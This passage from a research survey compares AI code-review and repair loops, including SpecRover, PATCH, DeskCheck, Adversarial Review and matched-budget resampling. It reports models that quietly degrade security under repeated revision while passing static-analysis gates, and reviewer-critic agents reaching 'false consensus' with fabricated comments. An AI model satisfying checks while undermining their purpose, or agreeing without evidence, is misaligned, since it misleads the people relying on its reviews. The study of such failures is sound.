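*Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models prefer their own code, using MBPP problems and hiding who wrote each solution. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also preferred Claude's solution, but only 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. Much of the gap between Claude and the other two judges came from Claude's preference for documented code. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. After the researchers gave all the code the same style, no judge showed a significant preference for its own. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

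In the experiment, a model chose between two solutions, while a reviewer in a repair loop judges a single patch. The result still gives little reason to think that self-preference is a major cause of false acceptances in code review.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that whether review by another company's model helped depended on which model wrote the code, which suggests that the reviewer's identity is not the most important factor. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by GPT-5.5, the review fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 correct ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 failing programs and broke 13 correct ones, which was significantly worse than leaving them unreviewed. Having Claude review its own programs made little difference. Claude was the stronger writer, so GPT-5.5, the weaker model, had fewer failing programs to fix and more correct ones it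 could break. The final pass rates of the two mixed arrangements did not differ significantly, so the difference in fixes and breakages is better established than any ranking of the arrangements.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that whether a model or a different one should review the model's work depends on the material. It scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the review finds. On code, reviews by the model that wrote it scored 40.7% and reviews by another model scored 37.2%. On documents, the scores were 24.5% and 42.1%. One possible reason for the difference is that reviewing code draws on the same programming knowledge as writing it. Combining one review by the original model with one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model, so different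 models notice partly different errors. The combination was not significantly better than two reviews by strong outside models.

### Security over repeated rounds

Repeated revision can also damage properties that ordinary tests do not cover. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs that analysis tools and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times with each of four kinds of prompt. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. The starting programs had none, so the percentage must be relative to a later round, but the published tables do not show which one.

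The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, general requests such as "Please improve this code to make it better" to 67, and requests for better security to 38. Given a general request, GPT-4o simplified a database function by removing the mechanism that kept user input separate from commands. Two rounds later, it built commands by joining pieces of text, which can let an attacker insert their own.

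The experiment is a worst case for a repair loop because GPT-4o had to change secure code in every round, with no verdict and no option to stop. It also covered only ten programs and one older model.

Chen, Bian and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 24 programs. GPT-4o again revised them for ten rounds, and 43.7% of its 96 revision sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. The share was 28.6% even when the prompts asked for better security. When only serious vulnerabilities were counted, the shares for GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were between 4.2% and 10.5%.

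They then tested whether it would help to add a gate, a rule that discards a revision unless it meets some condition. One gate used Semgrep, a static analyser that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Because an analyser can miss problems, Claude Opus 4.5 also counted security weaknesses in the first and last versions. The table shows how often that count rose for GPT-5-Nano.

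| Method | Sequences that ended with more weaknesses |
|---|---|
| No protection | 12.5% |
| Self-Refine | 10.4% |
| Keep a revision only if Semgrep finds nothing new | 20.8% |
| Keep a revision only if all tests pass | 22.9% |
| Require both conditions | 12.5% |
| Full system, which also protects existing security checks | 2.1% |

With the Semgrep gate, no sequence ended with a higher number of serious vulnerabilities as counted by Semgrep, but the hidden decline became more common. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input. Semgrep reported nothing because the remaining code matched none of its patterns.

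Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest that passing the scan made the model overconfident, so that it attempted larger changes, but their data do not support this well. The model changed about 71,300 lines in total with the gate and 72,000 without it, and a gate based on tests had the same effect as one based on the analyser. The percentages fit 96 sequences for each method, which would make the difference 20 against 12, small enough to be chance. It is safer to conclude that clean results from the analyser did not mean that security had been maintained. The count of hidden weaknesses also depends on a single model acting as judge.

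*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that most static analysers also raise many false alarms, and that two leading ones often disagree with experts about code written by language models. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies with new experiments, Kadam (2026) found that loops driven by an analyser reduced the number of issues it reported, but a separate judge rated the quality of the resulting code lower for every model.

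Estimates of how often the decline occurs depend partly on how researchers count it. Agyekum and Santos studied 5,968 runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote and repaired configuration files for cloud services, using messages from the security scanner Checkov. In 13.8% of the runs, a check that had passed later failed. But a check can apply to several resources, and may fail for one while passing for another. In 3.3% of the runs, a check went from passing for every resource to failing for every resource. This second count misses cases in which one of two storage areas loses its encryption.

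Agyekum and Santos also show that the common practice of reporting the best score so far hides such losses, because that score can never fall. In their runs it rose from 73% to 83% of checks passed, while the actual share dropped from 83.4% after the fourth repair to 82.6% after the fifth.

### What an acceptance rule adds

The specification experiment by Vaccarino and colleagues separates the effect of better criticism from the effect of a gate, which can reject a rewrite and keep the earlier version. Their system, DRAGO, replaces the model's review with fixed checks, such as whether the number of objects in the specification matches the number stated in the problem. A model then rewrites the specification. The gate accepts the rewrite only if it runs, reduces the weighted count of faults the checks find, and does not make the solver's result worse. No step uses the correct answer.

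In a paired comparison, they applied each kind of criticism with and without the gate, starting from the same specifications and allowing one round of repair. The table shows the final accuracy for three of their 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | No repair | Self-review | Self-review with gate | Fixed checks | Fixed checks with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (ProverQA-hard), Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.1% | 74.4% | 71.4% | 77.0% | 89.4% |
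| Planning (Planetarium), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 80.0% |
| Constraint problems (Text2Zinc), Qwen3-Coder 30B | 12.0% | 22.2% | 26.4% | 23.1% | 19.8% |

The gate had an unusually large effect in the first row. Without it, repairs based on the fixed checks corrected about as many specifications as they broke, and accuracy did not change. With it, accuracy rose by more than 12 points. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points on logic problems, 1.8 on constraint problems and 0.9 on planning. In the Text2Zinc row, the loop did better without the gate, possibly because the first specifications were so poor that almost any rewrite was worth keeping.

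Adding the gate to self-review raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average. Wherever self-review alone had lowered accuracy by at least a point, the gated version also scored below the result with no repair. A gate can only filter rewrites, not improve them, and it may discard a good rewrite that fixes something its checks do not cover. The fixed checks raised false alarms on 42.6% of the correct logic specifications, but the gate made these mostly harmless by rejecting 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken a correct answer.

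In the probability model, a gate raises q_c, the chance that a correct patch survives the reviewer's wrongful rejection, without improving the verdict. For program repair, a comparable rule would keep the old patch unless the new one passes every test the old one passed and corrects a specific failure that the controller can reproduce. The rule would lower q_w whenever it discarded a real repair. Chen, Bian and colleagues measured a similar loss in their full security system, which rejected 38.9% of proposed changes and completed 77.1% of the requested tasks.

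## Results from repair systems with a separate reviewer

A complete repair system has to find the faulty code, write a patch and often write its own tests, so it is hard to judge its reviewer from its overall score. SpecRover is the main case here because Ruan and colleagues (2024) reported the reviewer's individual verdicts as well as the overall score.

### How SpecRover reviews a patch

SpecRover extends an earlier system, AutoCodeRover, and divides the work among several agents. One writes a reproducer test, a short program meant to fail while the reported fault is present. Another searches the code for the fault and summarizes how each function it visits should behave. The patching agent uses the suspected locations and these summaries to write a patch.

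The reviewer runs the reproducer test on the original program and again on the patched one. Its prompt contains the issue, the patch, the test and the results of both runs, with a warning that the test and the patch may both be wrong. The reviewer gives a verdict on the patch and another on the test, and explains both. If it rejects the patch, the explanation goes to the patching agent, and if it rejects the test, the explanation goes to the agent that wrote the test.

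An approved patch must then pass the project's existing regression tests. If it fails, SpecRover tries again, up to three times. A correct fix sometimes has to change behaviour that an old test expects, so a selection agent can still use the issue text to choose one of the failed patches at the end.

### Two reviews in detail

In the task scikit-learn-15535, a user reported that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn for comparing two sets of labels crashed when the labels were letters stored as general Python objects. The crash occurred because a validation function, `check_array`, tried to convert the letters to decimal numbers in two places. SpecRover's first patch caught the error only at the first conversion, so the program continued and crashed at the second. The reviewer rejected the patch and explained that it "still tries to convert the array to float later in the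 code". The next patch handled both conversions and was correct.

The explanation identified the missing change, which a rejection alone would not have done. But the reviewer had the error output from the patched program, and the patching agent might have found the second conversion from that output without the explanation. Ruan and colleagues did not test this.

SymPy-21614 shows the value of judging the test separately from the patch. SymPy is an algebra library in which each expression has a `kind`, such as number or matrix, and the derivative of a matrix expression had an undefined kind. The patch correctly gave the derivative the kind of the expression being differentiated. The reproducer test, however, compared the kind, which is an object, with the text `'MatrixKind(NumberKind)'`. The two are never equal, so the test would have failed for every patch. Even its first check, on integrals,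 would have failed, although the issue described that case as working. A controller that used only the test result would have rejected a correct patch. The reviewer accepted the patch and rejected the test, citing the faulty comparison.

Explanations can also help the person who decides whether to merge. In pytest-7432, the correct patch changed 51 lines, mostly by re-indenting them. The reviewer explained that the patch moved a line-number correction out of a branch that the program sometimes skipped. Ruan and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations. They did not score the explanations as a whole, because they had no reference explanations to compare them with.

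### The 119 decisions

The SpecRover paper evaluates the reviewer's verdicts on the 119 SWE-bench Lite tasks for which SpecRover generated a reproducer test. It counts a patch as accepted only if the reviewer judged both the patch and the test correct.

| Reviewer's decision | Correct patches | Incorrect patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| Not accepted | 16 | 51 | 67 |
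| Total | 42 | 77 | 119 |

SpecRover's reviewer was right about 77 of the 119 patches, an accuracy of 64.7%. A program that rejected every patch would have had the same accuracy, because 77 of the patches were incorrect. That program would be useless because it would never find a correct patch, whereas the reviewer found 26 of the 42. Accuracy does not reflect this difference because it counts accepting an incorrect patch and rejecting a correct one as equal errors.

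The reviewer accepted 52 of 119 patches with a precision of 50.0%, meaning that half of the accepted patches were correct. Of all 119 patches, 35.3% were correct, so the reviewer improved precision by a factor of 1.4. Ruan and colleagues report an improvement of more than 1.8 times because they compare the 50.0% with the success rates of other tools, the best of which, Agentless, resolved 27.3% of the tasks. That comparison is less fair, since Agentless's figure covers all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, while the 50.0% covers only the patches that the reviewer accepted.

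The reviewer's verdicts were useful. Half of the accepted patches were correct, compared with 23.9% of the others, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 9 to 43 percentage points. A developer who read only the accepted patches would read two for every correct one, compared with 2.8 if they read all 119, but would miss 16 of the 42 correct patches. Without the regression tests, 48.3% of accepted patches were correct, so the tests contributed little of the improvement.

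Some of those 16 may not be misjudgements of the patch, because Ruan and colleagues do not separate rejections of the patch from rejections of the test. If the SymPy run had ended with the review described above, they would have counted it in the table as a false rejection, although both of the reviewer's verdicts were right.

The number of correct patches may also be too high. Ruan and colleagues compared all 93 of SpecRover's test-passing patches on SWE-bench Lite with the developers' fixes and found that 56 (60.2%) were equivalent in behaviour. If the same proportion held for the 26 accepted patches counted as correct, about 16 of the 52 accepted patches would be equivalent to the developers' fixes, though equivalence is a stricter standard than correctness.

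The reviewer accepted 62% of correct patches (s in the probability model) and 34% of incorrect ones (f), close to the mediocre reviewer in the worked example. It rejected about three incorrect patches for every correct one. At that ratio, a round of revision helps if the chance of fixing a rejected incorrect patch is more than 31% of the chance of breaking a rejected correct one. With a generator that was usually wrong, even this reviewer could therefore make repeated revision useful, provided that its verdicts in earlier rounds were about as reliable.

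### What SpecRover's overall score says about the loop

SpecRover resolved 31.0% of SWE-bench Lite and 19.3% of the full benchmark, compared with 19.0% and 12.4% for the earlier AutoCodeRover. The reviewer was only one of the changes between the two systems. SpecRover also added function summaries, reproducer tests and a selection agent. AutoCodeRover's scores came from GPT-4, while SpecRover used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and switched to GPT-4o when Claude's API returned an error.

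OpenDevin and Moatless Tools, which also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resolved 78 and 80 of the 300 Lite tasks, compared with SpecRover's 93. Much of SpecRover's gain over AutoCodeRover may therefore have come from the newer model. Its remaining advantage of 13 to 15 tasks reflects all the differences between SpecRover and those two tools, not only the reviewer.

SpecRover also resolved 12 tasks that none of the other leading open-source tools did. In six of them, its first patch was enough. In the other six, the reviewer or the regression tests rejected the first patch, and SpecRover succeeded after further attempts. These six are the clearest successes of the loop, but they are 2% of the benchmark, and retrying without any explanation might have resolved some of them too.

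Of SpecRover's 207 unresolved tasks, 107 had ambiguous descriptions, and a reviewer reading the same description could do little about that. In another 61, SpecRover edited the wrong location, and in the remaining 39 it made the wrong change in the right place. In 26 of those 39, the patch had the right idea but got a detail wrong. A review should be most useful in such cases, but either the reviewer missed the error or the revisions failed to correct it.

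An ablation that removes the reviewer and leaves the rest of the system in place would measure the reviewer's contribution directly. The December 2024 version of the SpecRover paper still does not include one.

### The reviewer in *PATCH*

*PATCH* uses three agents based on GPT-3.5: a tester, a developer and a reviewer. The tester reports the likely cause of a bug. The developer explains the code, looks at up to three similar past fixes, and writes a patch. The reviewer checks the patch against the commit message that a human programmer wrote for the real fix and the developer's summary of what the function should do. The exchange between reviewer and developer lasts at most three turns. The reviewer never runs the code, because the main benchmark has no tests. The published algorithm doesn't specify which patch to return if the reviewer approves none.

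The benchmark contained 3,112 Java bugs, and each agent received the locations of the faulty lines. A patch counted as correct only if it matched the human fix exactly. GPT-3.5 alone fixed 14.6% of the bugs with one patch per bug. Adding the tester raised this to 17.5%, then adding the developer's diagnosis raised it to 24.2%, and adding the reviewer raised it to 34.0%. The first turn of review accounted for about 4.4 points of the reviewer's 9.7-percentage-point gain, and the other two turns together accounted for about 5.3.

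The reviewer contributes more than any other agent, but this result is hard to generalise because of the commit message, which programmers normally write after fixing the bug. In one case, the faulty code was a short function that returned a list of states. Nothing in the function indicated that duplicates were unwanted, but the commit message described the bug as one that allowed duplicate states. Without the reviewer, the developer agent either left the return type as a list or changed it to another kind of list. With the reviewer, it matched the human fix by changing the type to a set, which cannot contain duplicates.

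The same case shows a weakness in exact-match scoring. The function returns a field declared as a list, so the new version would compile only if that declaration also changed, but the patch was still scored as correct. Exact matching would also have marked a working patch as wrong if its wording differed.

The commit message cannot explain the whole result, because GPT-4 fixed only 26.0% of the bugs with the message but without the agents. But each turn of review also gives the developer another attempt, and the experiment had no group that retried without comments. The 9.7 points therefore combine the effects of the verdict, the explanation and the extra attempts.

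### Ablations in newer systems

Researchers have since removed parts of the review loop from several other systems, though rarely the reviewer alone. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) describes a system that repairs generated tests instead of patches. Its critic decides whether a test needs another attempt, so removing the critic also removes every attempt after the first. *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair* (2026) compares two ways of repairing security faults, a full feedback loop and a single patch. *PhoenixRepair* (2026), which resolves repository issues, removes a component called iterative reflection.

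Two studies with newer models come closer to testing the review itself. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called DeskCheck and tests it with part of its reviewer switched off. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares patches before and after a review.

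| Source | Part removed | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* | Critic and repeated attempts | Valid tests fall by a relative 21%, to 29.4% of tasks |
| *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair* | Whole feedback loop | Repairs fall from 46 to 26 |
| *PhoenixRepair* | Iterative reflection | Resolved issues fall by a relative 3.4–4.0% |
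| Liu and colleagues | Reviewer's tracing of the code | Resolved tasks fall from 61 to 58 out of 100 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Second pass that reviews the patch | Resolved tasks fall from 413 to 407 out of 500 |

The largest effects appear where the ablation removes both the reviewer and the chance to try again, so these effects also include the value of further attempts. The tasks and models differ between rows, so the rows are not evidence that reviewers have become less valuable over time.

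### DeskCheck's audit of requirements

DeskCheck's reviewer, which Liu and colleagues call the audit, starts without the conversation that produced the patch. It lists the requirements in the issue, and for each one it chooses an input, predicts the correct output, and traces the patched code step by step without running it. If the traced result differs from the prediction, it reports a violation. The repair agent can then change the patch or dismiss the report as a false alarm.

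In a task from the code of Proton Mail, an email service, the audit found eight requirements, and the patch met six. One of the unmet requirements was to return an object with a subscription's renewal status, expiry date and plan name. The audit traced a sample subscription through the patch and found that the code returned only a formatted date. After the revision, the patch passed the hidden test for the fix.

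Liu and colleagues ran the ablation with the model MiniMax-M3 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. With no explicit tracing at any stage, the system resolved 53. Tracing while searching for the fault raised the number to 56, also tracing the first patch raised it to 58, and also tracing during the audit raised it to 61. The audit listed the requirements even without tracing, so the last gain reflects only the added tracing, not the whole reviewer. A difference of three tasks in 100 could also easily be due to chance.

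The largest gain, from 61 to 68, came when the system worked out inputs and expected outputs before writing its final tests. It then ran those tests, so it no longer had to predict what the patched code would do, though the expected outputs could still be wrong. Over all 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the full DeskCheck system resolved 65.3% with MiniMax-M3, compared with 54.7% for a standard agent, mini-SWE-Agent. The 10.5-point gain is the combined effect of all the stages.

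The option to dismiss a report seems to matter. Across three models, the audit reported violations in 804 patches. The repair agent changed 542 of them and dismissed the reports on the other 262, of which 126 passed the hidden tests. Many of the reports on those 126 were probably false alarms, and a loop that required a change after every rejection would have risked breaking the patches. The other 136 failed, so the agent may also have dismissed some valid criticism. Of the 542 changed patches, 327 (60.3%) passed, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many would have passed without the change.

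On tasks that the standard agents had failed, DeskCheck with MiniMax-M3 resolved 37% when the audit led to a change and 25% when it did not. The other two models showed a similar gap. The comparison was not randomised, and the audit may report violations most often in patches that are nearly right, which would be easier to fix anyway.

### A second look at 500 patches

Zhai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a patch for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and then review it. The model followed a set of procedures for checking its assumptions and the paths through the code, and could not run tests. Because the same model wrote and reviewed the patches, this is closer to self-critique than to a separate reviewer, but the study is one of the few to report both fix and break rates for a recent model on real repositories.

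The review fixed 8 of 93 failing patches (8.6%) and broke 2 of 407 passing ones (0.5%). The net gain of six tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and Zhai and colleagues did not test how well the model would have done if it had used the same extra computation in another way.

The model changed 88 of the 407 passing patches, and 86 of those still passed, so the low break rate did not come from leaving correct patches alone. Zhai and colleagues judged that 60 of these 86 changes addressed a possible fault in the original patch that the hidden tests had missed. For three of the 60, they had a new test that the original patch failed and the revised patch passed. One of the three concerned the comma that Python requires in a single-item tuple. For most of the others, they based their judgment on reading the code, without a test to confirm the fault. Even so, the hidden tests probably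 understate what the review achieved.

In one of the two broken patches, the review removed a necessary part of the original fix. In the other, it added a condition that read a variable before the program had given it a value. Both revised patches failed the test for the reported issue but passed every test that had passed before the fix, so a regression check alone would have accepted them.

Review showed no benefit in a smaller comparison with Claude Opus 4.8. The model resolved 33 of 44 tasks without a review, 33 after a review with the procedures, and 32 after an ordinary review. The ordinary review took about ten minutes per task on average.

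### Placing the old scores in time

SpecRover scored 31%, the highest among the open-source tools in its 2024 comparison. By November 2024, an updated version reached 37.3% on SWE-bench Lite and 46.2% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Kadam, the leading system on Verified had reached 97.00% by 1 September 2026. OpenAI had stopped using Verified in February 2026 because models had seen its tasks in training.

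Ruan and colleagues checked for memorisation by counting patches identical to the developers' fixes, and found 9 among the 93 that passed. This count is only a lower limit, because a model can also reproduce a memorised fix with slight changes. Memorisation especially weakens experiments on reviewers, because a review can add little when the generator has memorised the fix.

A system that scores 97% on SWE-bench Verified leaves only 15 of the 500 tasks unresolved, so the benchmark can measure very little improvement from adding a reviewer to the strongest systems.

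Better generators would also change the results in SpecRover's decision table. If the same reviewer, with the same error rates, judged patches of which 90% were correct, its precision would rise from 50% to 94%. But 84% of the patches it rejected would be correct, compared with 24% in the original experiment.

SWE-bench Pro leaves more room for improvement, but its tests reject many correct patches. Liu and colleagues had three people examine the 234 tasks that both DeskCheck and mini-SWE-Agent failed with MiniMax-M3. The evaluators judged 94 of DeskCheck's patches and 96 of mini-SWE-Agent's to be correct.

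## Comparisons of reviewer designs and of review with resampling

The scores of the repair systems described so far can't be used to rank their reviewers, because the systems differ in too many other ways. Some recent experiments keep the model and the tasks fixed and vary only the number of reviewers, whether the reviewers talk to each other, or what they can see. Others test whether the same model calls would produce better results if used for fresh attempts instead of review.

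### Six designs on the same tasks

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested six designs on 105 LiveCodeBench tasks, 57 labelled hard, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. In the simplest designs with review, one or two reviewers read the program in separate calls, and the generator revised it once.

MARS (Multi-Agent Review System) uses three reviewers that never see each other's work. Each returns a verdict, a confidence score from 1 to 5, its reasons and a list of errors. A meta-reviewer, instructed to weigh the reasons and not count votes, then either accepts the program or sends suggestions to the generator. The cycle runs at most twice. In Adversarial Review, a critic checks the reviewer's work before the generator sees it.

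| Design | Agents | All 105 tasks | Hard tasks solved (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Neither moving the review into a separate call nor adding a second reviewer made a difference. Adversarial Review solved 91 tasks, ten more than the generator alone, and eight of those ten were hard. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for that gain of about 1 point worse to 20 points better. Both designs were tested on the same tasks, so a paired analysis might narrow the interval. The evidence for Adversarial Review's five-point lead over MARS is even weaker, and in one passage Qiu and Gill put MARS at 85%, which would cut the lead to two points.

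The designs also used unequal amounts of computation. The one-reviewer design makes three calls, one each to write, review and revise, while MARS can make eleven. A single round of Adversarial Review can take ten calls before the generator changes anything, and further rounds may follow. Either the critic or the extra revisions may therefore explain the higher score. The experiment did not include a single reviewer allowed to repeat its review until it found nothing wrong, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

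### How the critic works, and how it failed

Adversarial Review has an inner and an outer loop. The program does not change during the inner loop. The reviewer writes a review, and a fresh critic checks whether each reported fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds, and they continue until they agree or reach five rounds. The generator then revises the program, which starts a new inner loop. The process ends when the reviewer finds no fault on first reading and the critic agrees at once.

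Because the inner loop produces a review without changing the code, Qiu and Gill could also score the reviews directly. They used SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real code changes from GitHub, and had GPT-5.2 match each design's comments to those of the human reviewers. For the F1 score, a comment counted as correct if it matched a human one.

| Design | F1 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Review, first version | 0.457 |
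| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Two reviewers | 0.503 |
| Adversarial Review, revised prompts | 0.533 |

The first version ranked last, below a single reviewer with no critic. Qiu and Gill use two cases to show what went wrong. In one, the reviewer approved a change and the critic objected, pointing out a bug that Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied confidently but cited no code. The critic gave way, and the final review left the bug out. MARS, whose reviewers had no opportunity to talk each other out of a finding, caught the same bug. In the other case, the reviewer reported one real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The critic endorsed them all and added another guess, and the judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

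Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. The agents could finish only by agreeing, so they agreed whether or not the code supported their conclusion. In a repair loop, the first case would be a false acceptance that two agents appeared to support.

The revised prompts let the critic agree with the review, disagree by citing code that contradicts it, or raise a concern that it cannot yet support. When the critic raises a concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the fault. When the critic agrees, the reviewer must keep its findings as they are. These rules raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533 with the same agents. But Qiu and Gill found the failures and tested the revised prompts on the same benchmark, and they did not tune the other designs' prompts in the same way. The 0.03 lead over two independent reviewers may not hold on new code.

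### Adversarial Review on repository issues

On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, the coding agent Claude Code resolved 71.6% without review, 72.6% with MARS and 75.2% with the first version of Adversarial Review, which lacked the rule about citing code. Adversarial Review's gain over no review is 18 issues, or 3.6 percentage points, with an interval, calculated as before, from about 2 points worse to 9 points better.

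Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent working alone. Unlike the other two designs, it also required the agent to write a plan naming the root cause and the alternatives it had ruled out, which the reviewer and critic examined before coding began. Part of the gain could come from the planning.

One issue in the plotting library Matplotlib shows what the critic can add. Clearing a plot also wiped the settings that kept some of its axis labels hidden. The agent alone and the agent with MARS each wrote a patch of 45 to 50 lines that restored the settings afterwards, and both patches failed the hidden tests. Adversarial Review's reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic objected. The final patch, about 20 lines long, prevented the settings from being wiped and passed the tests.

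Review had the opposite result on an issue in the astronomy library Astropy. The task was to add one option to a function that writes tables, and the agent alone added it in 24 lines. During the plan review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the matching `read()` function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the issue. The agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting, and its patch failed. Citing code would not obviously have prevented this, because the question was reasonable even though it wasn't part of the task.

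### One review agent or several

A second comparison gives little evidence that specialist reviewers do better. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared two multi-agent designs with single-agent versions of each on 328 Java changes. All the designs ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

Hydra Reviewer has 18 agents, each responsible for one aspect of quality, such as security or naming, and a final model call that merges their comments. Its single-agent counterpart puts all 18 sets of instructions into one prompt. A second pair of designs, also one multi-agent and one single-agent, uses agents that can call tools, including a defect predictor and a style checker. In the multi-agent version, each agent has one specialist tool and can hand control to another agent, while the single agent has all the tools. Language models graded the comments. A comment counts as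 accurate if it identifies problems correctly without adding errors, and as valid if it asks for a specific change.

| Design | Accurate | Partly accurate | Valid | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra Reviewer, 18 agents | 48.6% | 21.0% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One agent, combined prompt | 55.8% | 15.4% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Several agents with tools | 74.9% | 11.0% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with tools | 63.6% | 25.7% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

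The combined prompt beat Hydra Reviewer on accuracy and validity at about a thirtieth of the cost. The agents with tools had mixed results. The multi-agent version wrote more comments that were fully accurate, but one in five of its comments asked for no change, which gives a generator little to act on.

Li and colleagues also passed the comments to a separate program that revised the code. After revision, a model judge found an average of 1.64 semantic errors per patch with Hydra Reviewer's comments and 0.94 with comments from the combined prompt. For the agents with tools, the two versions led to patches of similar quality. No tests confirmed these counts, and the judge's agreement with two human annotators was only moderate on some aspects of quality. A human reviewer had commented on every change in the dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about which design would leave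 a correct patch alone.

### Why extra calls need a resampling baseline

Hydra Reviewer uses as many tokens on one review as 29 runs of the combined prompt. A whole repair loop can be compared with resampling in the same way. Suppose a generator solves a task in 30% of attempts. Four independent attempts include at least one correct patch 76% of the time, but a random choice among them is right only 30% of the time. A loop that uses four calls to write, review and revise, and succeeds 45% of the time, easily beats a single attempt, but whether it beats four attempts depends on how well the system can choose among them.

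Olausson and colleagues used tests as the judge in an equal-compute comparison of this kind, and the planning experiments used a sound verifier. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) made the comparison without an outside judge. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters answered 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The baseline asked the same question repeatedly and kept the most common answer, generating as many tokens as the method under test.

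No method was reliably better than repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own work, the method scored below this baseline, though not always by a reliable margin. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind.

In one test of judging alone, Mirzaei had the model generate eight answers and pick the best, then compared its choice with the most common of the eight. Choosing the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two benchmarks for the smallest model, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher for the largest, a difference that could be due to chance. Even larger models may well eliminate the difference.

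The ordinary version of Reflexion retries only when the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so the method never retried. It still compared well for the compute it used, because it made only one attempt. A repair loop with a lenient reviewer could fail in the same way without the results showing it, which is a reason to report how often the reviewer rejects patches.

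Resampling is easy in mathematics because correct answers match and can be counted. Two correct patches rarely have the same text, so a resampling baseline for code needs another way to choose among candidates, such as running tests or ranking them by a score.

### The matched-budget re-evaluation

In October 2026, Kadam published the broadest comparison of this kind for code, covering ten techniques and four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. The study is only partly relevant to bug repair because it focuses on maintainability, efficiency and security, and most of its tasks involve writing new code. It did, however, also measure correctness.

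The reviewer agent was the same model as the generator, working in a separate context with a written rubric. Each round was one review and one revision, so a budget of four calls allowed one full round and a budget of sixteen allowed seven. Best-of-n sampling used the whole budget to generate separate programs. It discarded those that failed the public tests, then ranked the rest by how few problems static analysers found.

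That ranking favours best-of-n on any count of analyser warnings, so Kadam gives most weight to four measures the ranker does not use: code complexity, a model judge's rating, and two security benchmarks that run the code. Testing these on four models gives 16 comparisons at four calls each. Best-of-n matched or beat the reviewer agent in 13 of them, and matched or beat Self-Refine in 15.

The reviewer agent was clearly better than best-of-n in three of 16 comparisons and clearly worse in four, with no clear difference in the other nine. It can be said to have matched or beaten best-of-n in 12 of 16, but only by counting those nine as matches. Self-Refine was clearly better than best-of-n in one comparison and clearly worse in eight, so the evidence against self-critique is much stronger than the evidence against a reviewer in a separate context.

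The correctness results matter more for repair. The table shows pass@1 on programming contests held after the models were trained and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 repository tasks released in July 2026. On DeepSWE, each unit of the budget is a complete run of a coding agent, and the agent receives the reviewer's comments between runs.

| Tasks and models | One attempt | Self-Refine | Reviewer agent | Best-of-4 |
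|---|---|---|---|---|
| New contests, average of 4 models | 35.6% | 35.3% | 35.3% | 36.6% |
| DeepSWE, average of 13 models | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.3% | 56.4% |
| DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2% | 68.5% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| DeepSWE, GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.6% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSWE, Gemini 4 Argon | 76.4% | 76.4% | 78.1% | 80.3% |

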